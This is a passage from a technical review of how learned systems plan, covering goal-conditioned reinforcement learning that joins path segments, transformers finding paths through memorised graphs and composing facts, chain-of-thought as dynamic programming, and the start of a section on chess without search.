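The planner never encountered the same state twice, so it couldn't have been looking up whole solutions. It used a practised sequence to reach new goals, as the five-step argument requires, but still had to search for where the sequence fitted and how to place the remaining blocks. It also formed its habits from whatever it had done before, good or bad. When a silhouette allowed several orders of placing the blocks, the planner preferred the practised one and examined the fewest nodes. That was harmless here because every order was correct,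 but the same preference could cause errors if the stored sequences were out of date.

Éltető and Dayan ran only simulations and left open whether people plan this way. The simulations also don't show that a neural network would learn to do it, because they wrote the tree search themselves and kept the store of habits in a separate statistical model. A single network would have to learn the sequences, recognise where they fit and work out the remaining steps with the same weights.

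## Training goal-reaching networks by joining path segments

Other researchers train a single network to estimate the distance from any state to any other, using its estimates for short paths to train its estimates for longer ones. This is the most direct test of the five-step argument, because the joining happens during training and the results end up in the weights.

The network usually learns from a fixed collection of trajectories, which are recordings of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. For example, a trajectory might record a simulated robot wandering through a maze. The trajectories are not labeled with goals, but every state in a trajectory can be treated as a goal that the agent reached from each earlier state. A trajectory of 1,000 steps therefore provides about half a million pairs of start and goal states.

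### Values that multiply

A goal-conditioned value function is a learned estimate, for any state *s* and any goal *g*, of how quickly an agent can get from one to the other. Researchers often express it as a score between 0 and 1. If the shortest route takes *d*(*s*, *g*) steps, the score is

*V*(*s*, *g*) = γ^*d*(*s*, *g*)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal one step away scores 0.99, a goal 100 steps away scores 0.366, and a goal the agent can't reach scores 0.

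The joining rule rests on the triangle inequality, *d*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *d*(*s*, *w*) + *d*(*w*, *g*), where *w* is any intermediate state. For scores, the sum becomes a product and the inequality turns round, because longer trips have lower scores:

*V*(*s*, *g*) ≥ *V*(*s*, *w*) × *V*(*w*, *g*)

If *w* lies on a shortest route, 100 steps from the start and 50 from the goal, the two legs have scores of 0.366 and 0.605. Their product, 0.221, is the score for the whole 150-step route.

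To choose actions, an agent also needs a score for each one, so researchers train the network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*), the score if the agent takes action *a* first. They then train a second network, the policy, to pick high-scoring actions that resemble the recorded ones. At run time, the policy picks each action in a single pass without comparing routes, so any ability to join segments must already be in its weights.

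### Earlier uses of the triangle inequality

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Leslie Kaelbling, whose 1993 work was the first on learning to reach arbitrary goals. In 2018, Vikas Dhiman and colleagues introduced Floyd–Warshall reinforcement learning, which applies the joining rule to learned values. Without a planner, methods of this kind worked only in toy problems such as grid worlds and simple mazes.

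In 2019, Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine waited until run time to join path segments. Their program looks for a chain of short hops to the goal through stored states that the agent has visited, using a learned distance as the length of each hop.

Tongzhou Wang and colleagues took another approach in 2023 with quasimetric reinforcement learning, or QRL, which builds the triangle inequality into the network. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the inequality but can differ between the outward and return trips, as with one-way streets. A quasimetric network's distances obey the inequality whatever its weights, but they can still be wrong. For example, a network that put every two places one step apart would obey the inequality.

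### How Transitive RL works

Transitive RL goes back to using the joining rule during training. In a table, the rule would be

*V*(*s*, *g*) ← max over *w* of [ *V*(*s*, *w*) × *V*(*w*, *g*) ]

with a score of 1 when the agent is already at the goal and γ when the goal is one step away. As with distances, repeating this update leads to the correct scores.

When a network estimates route lengths, taking the maximum score favors routes whose lengths the network underestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate states all lie on routes of exactly 100 steps, and the network's estimates for these routes have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 steps. The shortest estimate will typically be about 68 steps. The rule selects that estimate because its error makes the route look short, then uses it to compute the scores of longer trips, where the maximum again favors underestimates.

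Park and colleagues avoid taking this maximum directly. One training update goes as follows:

1. Pick a trajectory and two of its states, an earlier one *s* and a later one *g*.
2. Pick a random state *w* between them on the same trajectory.
3. Multiply the network's current scores for the two legs, using the exact score γ for any leg of one step.
4. Move the score for the whole trip towards this product, and move it further if the product is higher than the current score.
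5. Reduce the size of the change for long trips.

The fourth step uses expectile regression. Ordinary regression predicts the average of its targets, so if half the targets are 0.2 and half are 0.4, it gives 0.3. Expectile regression penalises estimates that are too low more than estimates that are too high. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it gives 0.34. The score is therefore weighted towards the better routes without depending on a single candidate.

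The fifth step gives shorter trips more weight to keep their estimates accurate, because every longer estimate depends on them. A trip's weight is 1/(1 + *d*)^λ, where *d* is its estimated distance and λ is a setting. If λ is 1, a trip of 9 steps has a weight of 1/10 and a trip of 99 steps has a weight of 1/100.

Restricting *w* to the same trajectory matters because a state recorded between two others always lies on a route between them, while most states elsewhere in the data don't. When Park and colleagues used random intermediate states instead, performance fell substantially.

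This restriction also makes Transitive RL a weaker test of the five-step argument. If *s*, *w* and *g* all come from one trajectory, that trajectory already contains the whole trip from *s* to *g*. Joining segments can improve the estimate of the trip's length, but the rule never links a start in one trajectory to a goal in another.

### Comparison with other ways of learning

Park and colleagues compared three training rules, keeping most other settings the same. One-step learning uses the Bellman equation to compute each state's score from the score of the next state. The score for a goal 3,000 steps away then depends on a chain of 3,000 estimates, whereas joining segments could cover the distance in 12 rounds. Monte Carlo learning avoids this chain by using the number of steps the agent actually took. If the agent wandered for 500 steps before reaching a place 50 steps away, the network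 learns a distance of 500.

In two of the tasks, a robot arm presses buttons to solve Lights Out, the puzzle that suits joining path segments because the order of presses doesn't matter. In the third, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Each task has five start-goal pairs, and the training data contain about a billion recorded steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | One-step | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
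|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| Lights Out, 4 by 6 | 13 | 37 | 51 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |

Earlier methods based on the triangle inequality, including QRL, scored zero on both puzzles and no more than 3 percent in the maze. Results also differed greatly between goals, which the averages don't show. On the larger puzzle, Transitive RL always solved the first problem but never the fifth. In the maze, it succeeded 99 percent of the time on one goal, compared with 84 percent for Monte Carlo learning, but only 44 percent on another, compared with 83 percent.

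Another method, *n*-step learning, counts *n* recorded steps before it uses an estimate. With the best *n* for each task, it did as well as Transitive RL. The main advantage of joining in these tests was that it didn't require finding the right *n*.

### Lucky routes and unconnected pairs

Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, identify two faults in the rule and propose a repair called Grounded Transitive RL, or GTRL. One fault appears when actions have random results. Suppose an agent stands on a teleporter that sends it to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B, so the trip takes either 2 steps or 11. With γ = 0.99, the true score is

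½ × (0.99² + 0.99¹¹) = 0.938

which is equivalent to a certain trip of 6.4 steps. But some recordings show the agent going from the teleporter to A, and Transitive RL treats this as a step the agent can choose. It therefore estimates the score at 0.99² = 0.980, or 2 steps. If there were also an ordinary path of 4 steps, with a score of 0.961, the agent would wrongly prefer the teleporter.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the rule converges to the score of the luckiest route, on which every random event favors the agent. More data doesn't correct this error. It comes from giving every recorded step the full score γ, as if the agent could repeat the step at will. Joining segments doesn't cause the error, because the triangle inequality still holds when there is randomness.

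The other fault, which matters more for planning towards new goals, is that a pair of states gets a training target only if some trajectory passes through the start and later the goal. In a table, any other pair would keep its initial score, and a network can at best extrapolate from the pairs it trains on.

GTRL repairs both faults with one-step learning, the method that Transitive RL was designed to replace. It takes half its training goals from anywhere in the data and sets each target to γ times the estimated score of the next recorded state. These targets need no intermediate state, and over many recordings they average out the effects of luck. When a joined target is also available, GTRL uses the larger of the two. It also gives less weight to goals that the agent could reach only through a lucky outcome.

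The tests used OGBench, a standard collection of goal-reaching tasks. Its "stitch" tasks provide only short recordings, each covering four cells of a maze, and a test trip can require up to eight of them. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Type of task | Transitive RL | GTRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch (5 tasks) | 9.8 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| Random teleporters (4 tasks) | 32.5 | 42.2 | 38.0 |
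| Standard (10 tasks) | 55.2 | 72.7 | 53.5 |

The stitch tasks improved most, as the diagnosis predicts. Without goals taken from other trajectories, GTRL's success rate fell by up to 60.6 percentage points on tasks without randomness. But with these goals, the targets for unconnected pairs come from the one-step rule rather than from joining. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning intermediate states for such pairs.

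QRL was the best other method on the stitch tasks, mainly because it succeeded 84 percent of the time when a simple point moved through a large maze, where no other method exceeded 34 percent. When a four-legged robot had to cross the same maze, its success rate was only 18 percent. QRL's built-in geometry seems to help most when a state is little more than a position.

### Learning short trips first

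Transitive RL trains on short and long trips in random order, so it often computes a long trip's score from short trips' scores that are still wrong. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the smaller subproblems first. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) applies the same order to training a network. Its method, DCRL, splits a stretch of trajectory at its midpoint, splits each half again, and continues down to single steps. It trains on the single steps first, then on longer and longer pieces up to the whole stretch.

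DCRL always uses the midpoint, so it never chooses between candidates and can't favour overrated ones. It succeeded 93 percent of the time in the giant humanoid maze, 100 percent on the smaller Lights Out puzzle and 87 percent on the larger one. On the same tasks, *n*-step learning succeeded 78, 92 and 53 percent of the time. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order and trained on long stretches first, success in the maze fell from 93 to 18 percent. Splitting at a random point instead of the midpoint made almost no difference.

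One experiment measured how errors grow with distance in a simple environment called a combination lock. Its states form a line, and at each one, the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. With 1,024 states, training in short-to-long order hardly mattered, as the average error on long trips was 1.78 steps with the order and 1.61 without it. With 2,048 states, the error rose to 9.14 steps without the order but stayed roughly level with it.

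The midpoint rule works only within a single trajectory, so DCRL adds *n*-step learning to link different trajectories. Without *n*-step learning, average success on ten standard OGBench tasks fell from 68 to 45 percent. DCRL also assumes that actions have predictable results.

Factors other than distance also limit DCRL, since it often failed on tasks that involve moving four or eight cubes, which take fewer steps than the giant maze. It succeeded 37 percent of the time with four cubes and 5 percent with eight, compared with 74 and 15 percent for a method that uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them.

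### Pairs that never occur together

Stitching means getting from a start to a goal when the training data contain both but never in the same trip. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) distinguishes this from reaching a goal outside the training data, which requires extrapolation as well as new combinations.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) further divides stitching into two kinds. In exact stitching, one trajectory leads from *s* to *w* and another from the same *w* to *g*. In generalised stitching, the trajectories share no intermediate state, so the network has to connect them through similar states. Realistic tasks usually require the generalised kind because paths rarely cross in spaces with many dimensions, just as a fly in an empty room crosses its own path far less often than an ant on a sheet of paper.

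Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested exact stitching on a six-by-six board where an agent picked up boxes and put them down. During training, the boxes started in one quarter of the board and the agent moved them to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves like those in training. An agent trained by one-step learning was nearly perfect with one box but never succeeded with four.

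Part of the reason was that the agent reached unfamiliar states. If it carried one box to the goal quarter before bringing the others to the intermediate quarter, the boxes were spread across the board in an arrangement that had never occurred in training. The agent had practised both halves of the plan, but not every state that could arise as it switched from the first to the second.

A second test used only familiar states. In training, some boxes were already in place and the agent moved the rest, but in the test it had to move them all. Both one-step and Monte Carlo learning performed well despite this change, although Monte Carlo learning has no rule for joining trips. Using a larger network narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than switching between the two learning methods did. A quasimetric network widened the gap, perhaps because its ability to represent different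 lengths for a trip and its return is unnecessary on this board, where the two are always equal.

The Monte Carlo result shows that a network can generalize to new start-goal pairs even when training does not explicitly join path segments. It may do this by representing similar situations in similar ways, which is closer to interpolation than to joining.

### Intermediate states at run time

The alternative is to choose intermediate states, or waypoints, after the agent receives the goal. In HIQL (2023), one policy proposes a waypoint and another tries to reach it. On the five stitch environments in *MSPR* (2026), HIQL averaged 87 percent with exact state measurements and 57 percent with images, compared with 61 and 49 percent for the best methods without waypoints. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a generative model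 to propose the waypoints and also beats direct policies on most stitch tasks.

Other methods continue the 2019 approach of searching a graph of stored states. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, GAS and their own BGP, with methods that don't build a graph. The table gives success rates in percent for a four-legged robot trained on short recordings.

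| Method | Source of waypoints | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | none | 18 | 0 |
| CGCIVL | none | 79 | 36 |
| HIQL | learned policy | 67 | 2 |
| GAS | graph search | 96 | 88 |
| BGP | graph search | 93 | 88 |

CGCIVL trains its network to estimate links between different recordings conservatively. It did best among the methods without a graph, but the two graph planners succeeded more than twice as often in the giant maze. Their success shows that the short recordings contain enough information for most of these trips. The other networks had the necessary path segments in their training data but couldn't combine them into a working policy.

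Even with a graph, GAS failed completely when a simple point had to cross the giant maze, while QRL succeeded half the time. GAS also struggled with random teleporters, where Bae and colleagues describe a fault much like the one in Transitive RL. They call it a path mirage, a route that looks good because it worked by luck in the recordings. BGP puts waypoints where the recorded outcomes diverge and accounts for all the places the agent might end up. On teleporter tasks with short recordings, the robot succeeded 92 percent of the time with BGP, compared with 39 percent with GAS.

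BGP estimates long distances by adding up short ones along a path through the graph. When Bae and colleagues used the network's direct estimate of the whole distance instead, average success on two teleporter tasks fell from 91.2 to 46.8 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because BGP trains its network only on short segments.

Some researchers use waypoints during training and remove them afterwards, so that the finished policy needs only the final goal. This can fail when a waypoint specifies only a position, because a robot can reach it in a posture that makes the rest of the route impossible. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) found that one such method had trouble with simulated hopping and walking robots. Their own method rewards the policy for reaching all the waypoints on a route, which favours actions that also leave it able to reach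 the later ones.

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) train a policy to move in the direction of a useful earlier state and later give it the direction of the goal. They prove that the two directions nearly match if the earlier state lies close to a shortest path, but their method for choosing that state doesn't guarantee that it will.

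### From short trips to long ones

A network that has learned to join path segments should be able to make long trips after training only on short ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach relate this ability to a property they call planning invariance (*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A policy has this property if it takes the same action whether its target is the final goal or a waypoint on the way, so adding a planner would not help it.

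They proved that if a policy based on a quasimetric acts perfectly on all trips shorter than some limit, it can do the same at any distance. Suppose the limit is 10 metres and the goal is 20 metres away. A waypoint halfway is close enough for the policy to handle, and planning invariance means it takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint. It therefore handles trips of 20 metres, and the same reasoning extends to 40, 80 and so on.

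The proof requires perfect performance on short trips everywhere, which real networks don't achieve. Myers and colleagues therefore measured how much of the success rate remains when the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, a quasimetric network kept about 80 percent, and networks that used an ordinary straight-line distance between their internal representations kept about 50 percent. At these rates, after three doublings, when the goal is eight times as far away, the first network would keep about 51 percent of its original success rate and the others about 12.5 percent. In another test, they trained a four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and then tested it on more distant ones. The success rate fell less with some methods than with others, but no method generalised perfectly.

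Success falls much faster in complicated mazes. *MSPR* reports that, with short recordings, HIQL's success rate for the four-legged robot was 93 percent in the medium maze, 67 percent in the large one and 2 percent in the giant one. If success halved with each doubling of distance, the drop from 67 to 2 percent would take about five doublings, or a trip 32 times as long, but the giant maze is far less than 32 times as big as the large one. Similarly, *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that policies trained to imitate recorded actions generalise moderately well in small mazes and poorly in larger ones. These policies do better when they are also trained on artificially generated goals.

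These networks therefore work for some pairs of states that never appeared together in training, most reliably when the trip needs only a few recorded pieces and passes through states well covered by the training data. The distance at which they fail varies by task. Errors in the combination lock stayed small up to about 1,000 steps even without careful ordering, but one-step learning failed with four boxes on a board of 36 squares. For the four-legged robot, most methods without a graph stopped working between the large maze and the giant one.

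## Whether transformers join the paths they have memorised

A simulated robot can fail to cross a maze for reasons unrelated to joining path segments, such as bad posture at a corner. Path-finding on a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, removes these complications. Researchers train a transformer on written paths through one fixed graph with one-way edges, then ask it for a path between two nodes that no training path connected. The prompt contains only the start and the goal, so all the information the transformer uses about the graph must come from its weights.

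### Paths through a memorised graph

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) set up the version of this test that later work builds on. Each training line gives the start, the goal and then the whole path. A path from node 4 through node 7 to node 9 becomes "4 9 4 7 9". In the test, the network gets "4 9" and has to write the rest.

A planner with two tables could do this perfectly. An adjacency table records which nodes have an edge between them, and a reachability table records which nodes can eventually reach which goals. At each step, the planner picks a node that is next to the current one and can reach the goal. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can hold both tables in its weights. In a simplified version, it gives each candidate *k* for the next node the score

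score(*k*) = *M*(current node, *k*) + *V*(goal, *k*)

where *M* is the learned adjacency table and *V* is the learned reachability table.

The model learns these tables only from the paths in its training data. An entry in *M* stays high if some training path uses that edge. An entry in *V* stays high if some training path to that goal passes through *k* after its start. Gradient descent pushes the other entries down. When Wang and colleagues inspected trained networks, they could clearly see the observed edges and observed reachability in the weights. But if one node could reach another only through a combination of training paths, the weight for that pair was almost the same as for an unconnected pair.

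Suppose a network is trained on three one-step paths, from A to B, from B to C and from A to D, where D is a dead end. It must then get from A to C. With idealised entries of 1 and 0, the candidates for its first step score as follows.

| Next node | Edge from A | Seen on the way to C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B gets no point for reaching C from the path between them, because that path starts at B and the network never has to choose it. This leaves three options with the same score, so the network is equally likely to go to B, turn into the dead end, or jump straight to C along an edge that doesn't exist.

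One more training path, from E through B to C, breaks the tie. B now scores 2, and the network can go from A to B to C even though no training path connects A with C. The network can therefore add a single edge to a stored answer about the goal, as the Bellman equation does, but it can't combine two stored answers at an intermediate state, which the joining rule requires.

Wang and colleagues sorted the test pairs by degree, their term for the number of edges between the start and the nearest node with a stored answer for that goal. The pair A and C has degree 2 without the extra training path and degree 1 with it. Accuracy was much lower on pairs of degree 2 or more, even in networks with six layers and six attention heads.

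According to Wang and colleagues, more training on the same paths wouldn't help, because the training loss is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies in its data. A network that inferred unseen connections would give some probability to steps that never appeared in the data, which would raise its loss. The goal-reaching networks had a similar problem with pairs of states that no recording connected.

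### Predicting more than one step ahead

Language models are normally trained to predict only the next token, but multi-token prediction also trains them to predict later ones. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that this recovers some of the missing reachability. The network still writes one token at a time in the test, so any improvement must come from the weights it learned in training.

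Their network has an added transfer layer, which turns the network's prediction of the next node into a prediction of the node after that. To do this well, the transfer layer has to learn which nodes follow which, so it becomes another adjacency table.

Suppose one training path goes from E to F to B to C, and another includes the edge from A to B. When the network is at E with C as the goal, it has to predict B two steps ahead. If it gives B too low a probability, training raises the reachability entry for every node that the transfer layer links to B. These nodes include A as well as F, so the network stores that A leads to C, although no training path to C passed through A.

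The correction also strengthens a false edge from E to A. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in a simplified network. Reachability that could be learned only from the second prediction had an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.63 for reachability seen directly. False edges averaged 0.16 and real ones 1.90, so the benefit was much larger than the damage.

They then trained full networks on random graphs of 100 nodes. In some versions, they gave the transfer layer the true next node during training, so that an error in predicting that node wouldn't interfere with learning to predict the one after it. The table shows the percentage of correct paths by degree.

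| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two tokens | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two tokens, next node supplied | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Two tokens, next node supplied, six-layer transfer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |
| Three tokens, next node supplied, six-layer transfer | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

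The best versions gained about 9 points at degree 2 and 14 points at degree 3, but they still failed on more than half of the hardest pairs. Each additional token should in theory extend the stored reachability backwards by one edge, but the third token added little. Without the other changes, training on three tokens did slightly worse at degree 2 than training on one. Some of the successes at high degrees are probably luck, because a random graph with this many edges often has several routes to the goal.

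The method also needs a large enough network. On graphs of 300 nodes, two-token training lowered accuracy at degree 2 from 56 to 50 percent when the network represented each node with 120 numbers. With 320 numbers, two-token training raised accuracy slightly, and supplying the next node raised it to 65 percent. On Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, the best version scored 86 percent with the largest training set, compared with 78 percent for one-token training.

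Another approach compensates at run time for gaps in what the network has stored, instead of filling them. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained networks to write a special token whenever they had just taken an edge that doesn't exist. A separate program then discards the attempt and starts again. To recognise such an edge, a network needs only the adjacency table, which networks learn well. On graphs of 300 nodes, the networks gave the special token an average probability of 99.7 percent after a false step.

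If attempts succeed independently with probability π, the chance of success within *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − π)^*K*. A network that succeeds 30 percent of the time would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. A network that almost never picks the right first step for a particular pair would gain much less from retrying. Retrying is also a simple form of search, since the system generates candidate paths and rejects those that fail a check.

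### Graphs that work like maps

Some networks learn connections that were absent from their training data. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers to predict whether one node can reach another, then tested them on pairs left out of training. On a one-way grid of 100 nodes, the networks were almost perfect. On ten separate chains of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed near 80 percent, and making the network bigger didn't help. Accuracy came close to 100 percent when the chains were at least twice as long, which also provided more training examples.

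A network does not need to join memorised paths to tell whether one node in a grid can reach another. If every edge leads right or up, the node at (2, 3) can reach the one at (5, 4) because neither coordinate has to decrease. The network only needs to learn each node's coordinates and compare them. Separate chains are harder because no single ordering of the nodes shows which can reach which, so the network also has to learn which chain each node belongs to.

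*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports a similar result for finding whole paths. Each graph has several long arms that meet at the start, and the network has to choose the arm that ends at the goal. Researchers designed this task to make models trained on next-token prediction fail. But networks that had memorised the graph's edges in their weights succeeded, apparently because their internal representations of the nodes reflected the layout of the whole graph.

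ALPINE's result therefore doesn't hold for every transformer or every graph. A network can learn connections it hasn't seen when the graph's layout makes them easy to infer, but random graphs probably lack such a layout. This is closer to interpolation than to joining memorised paths, so it only partly supports the five-step argument. It would let a network plan for new goals in a space with a simple geometry, but wouldn't help it chain arbitrary facts.

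### Two facts in a single pass

Stored facts form a graph too, with people and things as nodes. To answer "In what year was the author of *Dracula* born?" without writing out any steps, a language model has to get from *Dracula* to Bram Stoker and from Bram Stoker to 1847 in one pass through its layers. Models often fail to combine the two facts even when they have stored both.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. The questions used only 95 percent of the facts, so the network learned the remaining 5 percent without ever having to combine them with other facts.

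The network learned to answer new questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95 percent. Later in training, it also learned to answer questions whose first fact had never appeared in a two-step question. But when the second fact had never appeared in one, accuracy stayed near chance.

This happens because of where the network stores its facts. It had worked out the intermediate entity by its fifth layer, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But when a question involved a single fact, the network had already found the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only converted it into output. They therefore never learned to look up that fact. In the *Dracula* example, the network stores Stoker's birth year in lower layers, but the computation has already passed those layers by the time it retrieves Stoker's name.

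One remedy is to store the facts a second time, in the upper layers. When Zhang and colleagues gave those layers extra training on the 5 percent of facts, the network answered many more of the questions it had failed. Their other remedy was a looped transformer, which runs the same four layers twice, so every fact available in the first pass is also available in the second. It answered 97 percent of questions correctly when only the second fact was new to two-step questions and 84 percent when both were. On questions in ordinary language, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

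In these experiments, each entity had 20 facts, so almost every intermediate entity had already played that role in training with some other fact. But looping didn't help when Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used intermediate entities that never appeared in any two-step training question. Both standard and looped transformers answered almost none of the test questions.

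Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that pass on the intermediate entity in the same form as an input word, the form in which the lower layers learned their facts. Two of their three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then fell. The network could still recall both facts when its accuracy fell, so it had lost the ability to combine them.

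Training can also target the intermediate result directly. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), models trained to produce specified intermediate states did about as well on two-step questions as models that wrote out their reasoning. However, someone has to provide those states for training, because ordinary text doesn't.

### Joining inside the layers

The networks described so far had to retrieve the pieces of a path from their weights. If the prompt lists the graph's edges instead, the weights need to contain a general method for joining edges, but nothing about that particular graph. The network also has to hold the intermediate results while it works on the problem.

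Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found such a method inside small transformers. For each node in the prompt, the network keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it. At each layer, the network can expand this set by merging in the set of a node at its edge.

Suppose the prompt lists a chain of nodes from 1 to 9. At first, each node's set extends one step ahead. Node 1 merges its set with node 2's and now reaches node 3. The other nodes do the same, so node 3 now reaches node 5, and merging with its set takes node 1 to node 5. One more merge takes node 1 to node 9. The reach doubles with each merge, as it does with the joining rule. The trained networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, so their reach didn't always double from one layer to the next.

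A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of merges before it produces a token. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check whether each possible next step leads to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps.

| Layers | Steps it can look ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 |
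| 8 | 33 |
| 13 | 1,025 |

If the goal is farther away than this, their network simply tries the next unvisited node.

The proof shows that, with suitable weights, 13 layers are enough for 1,000 steps, so depth isn't the main obstacle for graphs that fit in a prompt. Learning those weights is harder. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on 883 million examples, using graphs of up to 41 nodes. A network trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs got larger, and using larger networks didn't fix this.

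Doubling also requires somewhere to keep all the sets. When the prompt lists the edges, every node has its own position in the text, and the network can update all the positions at once. A prompt such as "4 9" provides only two positions, so a network that has memorised the graph probably can't merge the sets in parallel. It would have to follow the path one lookup at a time, and each fact would have to be available at the layer that needs it. If so, the fixed number of layers limits joining memorised facts much more than joining facts in the prompt.

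Transformers can have difficulty joining facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on short texts that gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were born in the same years as them. Finding the birth year of one of the others takes two steps. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about half the questions correctly, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models are small by current standards, so the result mainly shows how slowly models learn this skill from ordinary text.

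Training networks to predict several tokens ahead helps here too, but for a different reason than with memorised graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave networks graphs with two arms of five nodes. Networks trained to predict only the next token reached 50 percent accuracy, no better than choosing an arm at random. Training always gives the network the correct earlier steps, and after the first step each node has only one way forward, so the network can get the rest of every path right without learning to choose the right arm.

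With two-token training, accuracy reached 100 percent. A small two-layer version of the network had learned to work backwards. Its first layer finds the goal, and its second finds the node with an edge leading to that goal. The effect was even larger on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Accuracy rose from 10 percent with next-token training to 87 percent with seven-token training. Because each problem in these tests supplies its own facts, the improvement is in how the network joins them.

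### Written steps as a table

A language model that writes out its reasoning gets around both the fixed number of layers and the problem of where facts are stored, because each word it writes goes back in at the bottom layer. Once the model has written "Bram Stoker", it can look up his birth year in the layers that store it, as it would for a question that named him.

The written text also works as a table for dynamic programming. To find the distance from Los Angeles to Seattle, a model could write three lines, each combining an earlier result with a leg stored in its weights.

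| Written line | Taken from an earlier line | Taken from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to Sacramento: 385 miles | – | 385 |
| Los Angeles to Portland: 965 miles | 385 | 580 |
| Los Angeles to Seattle: 1,140 miles | 965 | 175 |

If there were two ways to reach Portland, the model could write down both totals and continue from the smaller one. Each line takes only one addition, so a longer trip requires more lines instead of more layers.

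*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) reviews proofs of how much writing out intermediate steps extends what a transformer can solve. Without these steps, a transformer can solve only problems that suit a shallow, highly parallel computation. With them, it can carry out dynamic programming and, given enough steps, solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size).

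Ma and Sojoudi showed that two layers are enough for depth-first search if the network writes down every node it visits. Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to the last node with an untried edge. One part of the network uses this record to find unvisited neighbours, and another finds the node to go back to. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer by hand and trained the second on relabelled copies of a single graph. The network then chose correctly at all 64,325 test points in 300 new graphs, although each graph had only 16 nodes.

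Learning to use written steps can still be hard. Saparov and colleagues found that three-layer transformers could learn depth-first search on every graph size they tested, but larger graphs were harder to learn. Bigger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total, because each example took much more.

Writing out steps also doesn't by itself reduce how much a network has to memorise. Yu and colleagues proved that, for some sets of *N* questions and answers, the number of parameters has to grow roughly in proportion to *N* whether or not the transformer writes out its reasoning. Writing saves storage only when a rule can build the answers from a smaller set of pieces, as addition builds a route's total from its legs. The model still needs every piece, in its weights or its prompt.

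## How much run-time search stored knowledge has replaced

Chess is a good place to measure how much search a trained network can replace. Most strong engines combine a network that judges positions with a search through future moves and replies, and researchers can switch off the search to see how much worse the engine plays.

### Chess without looking ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

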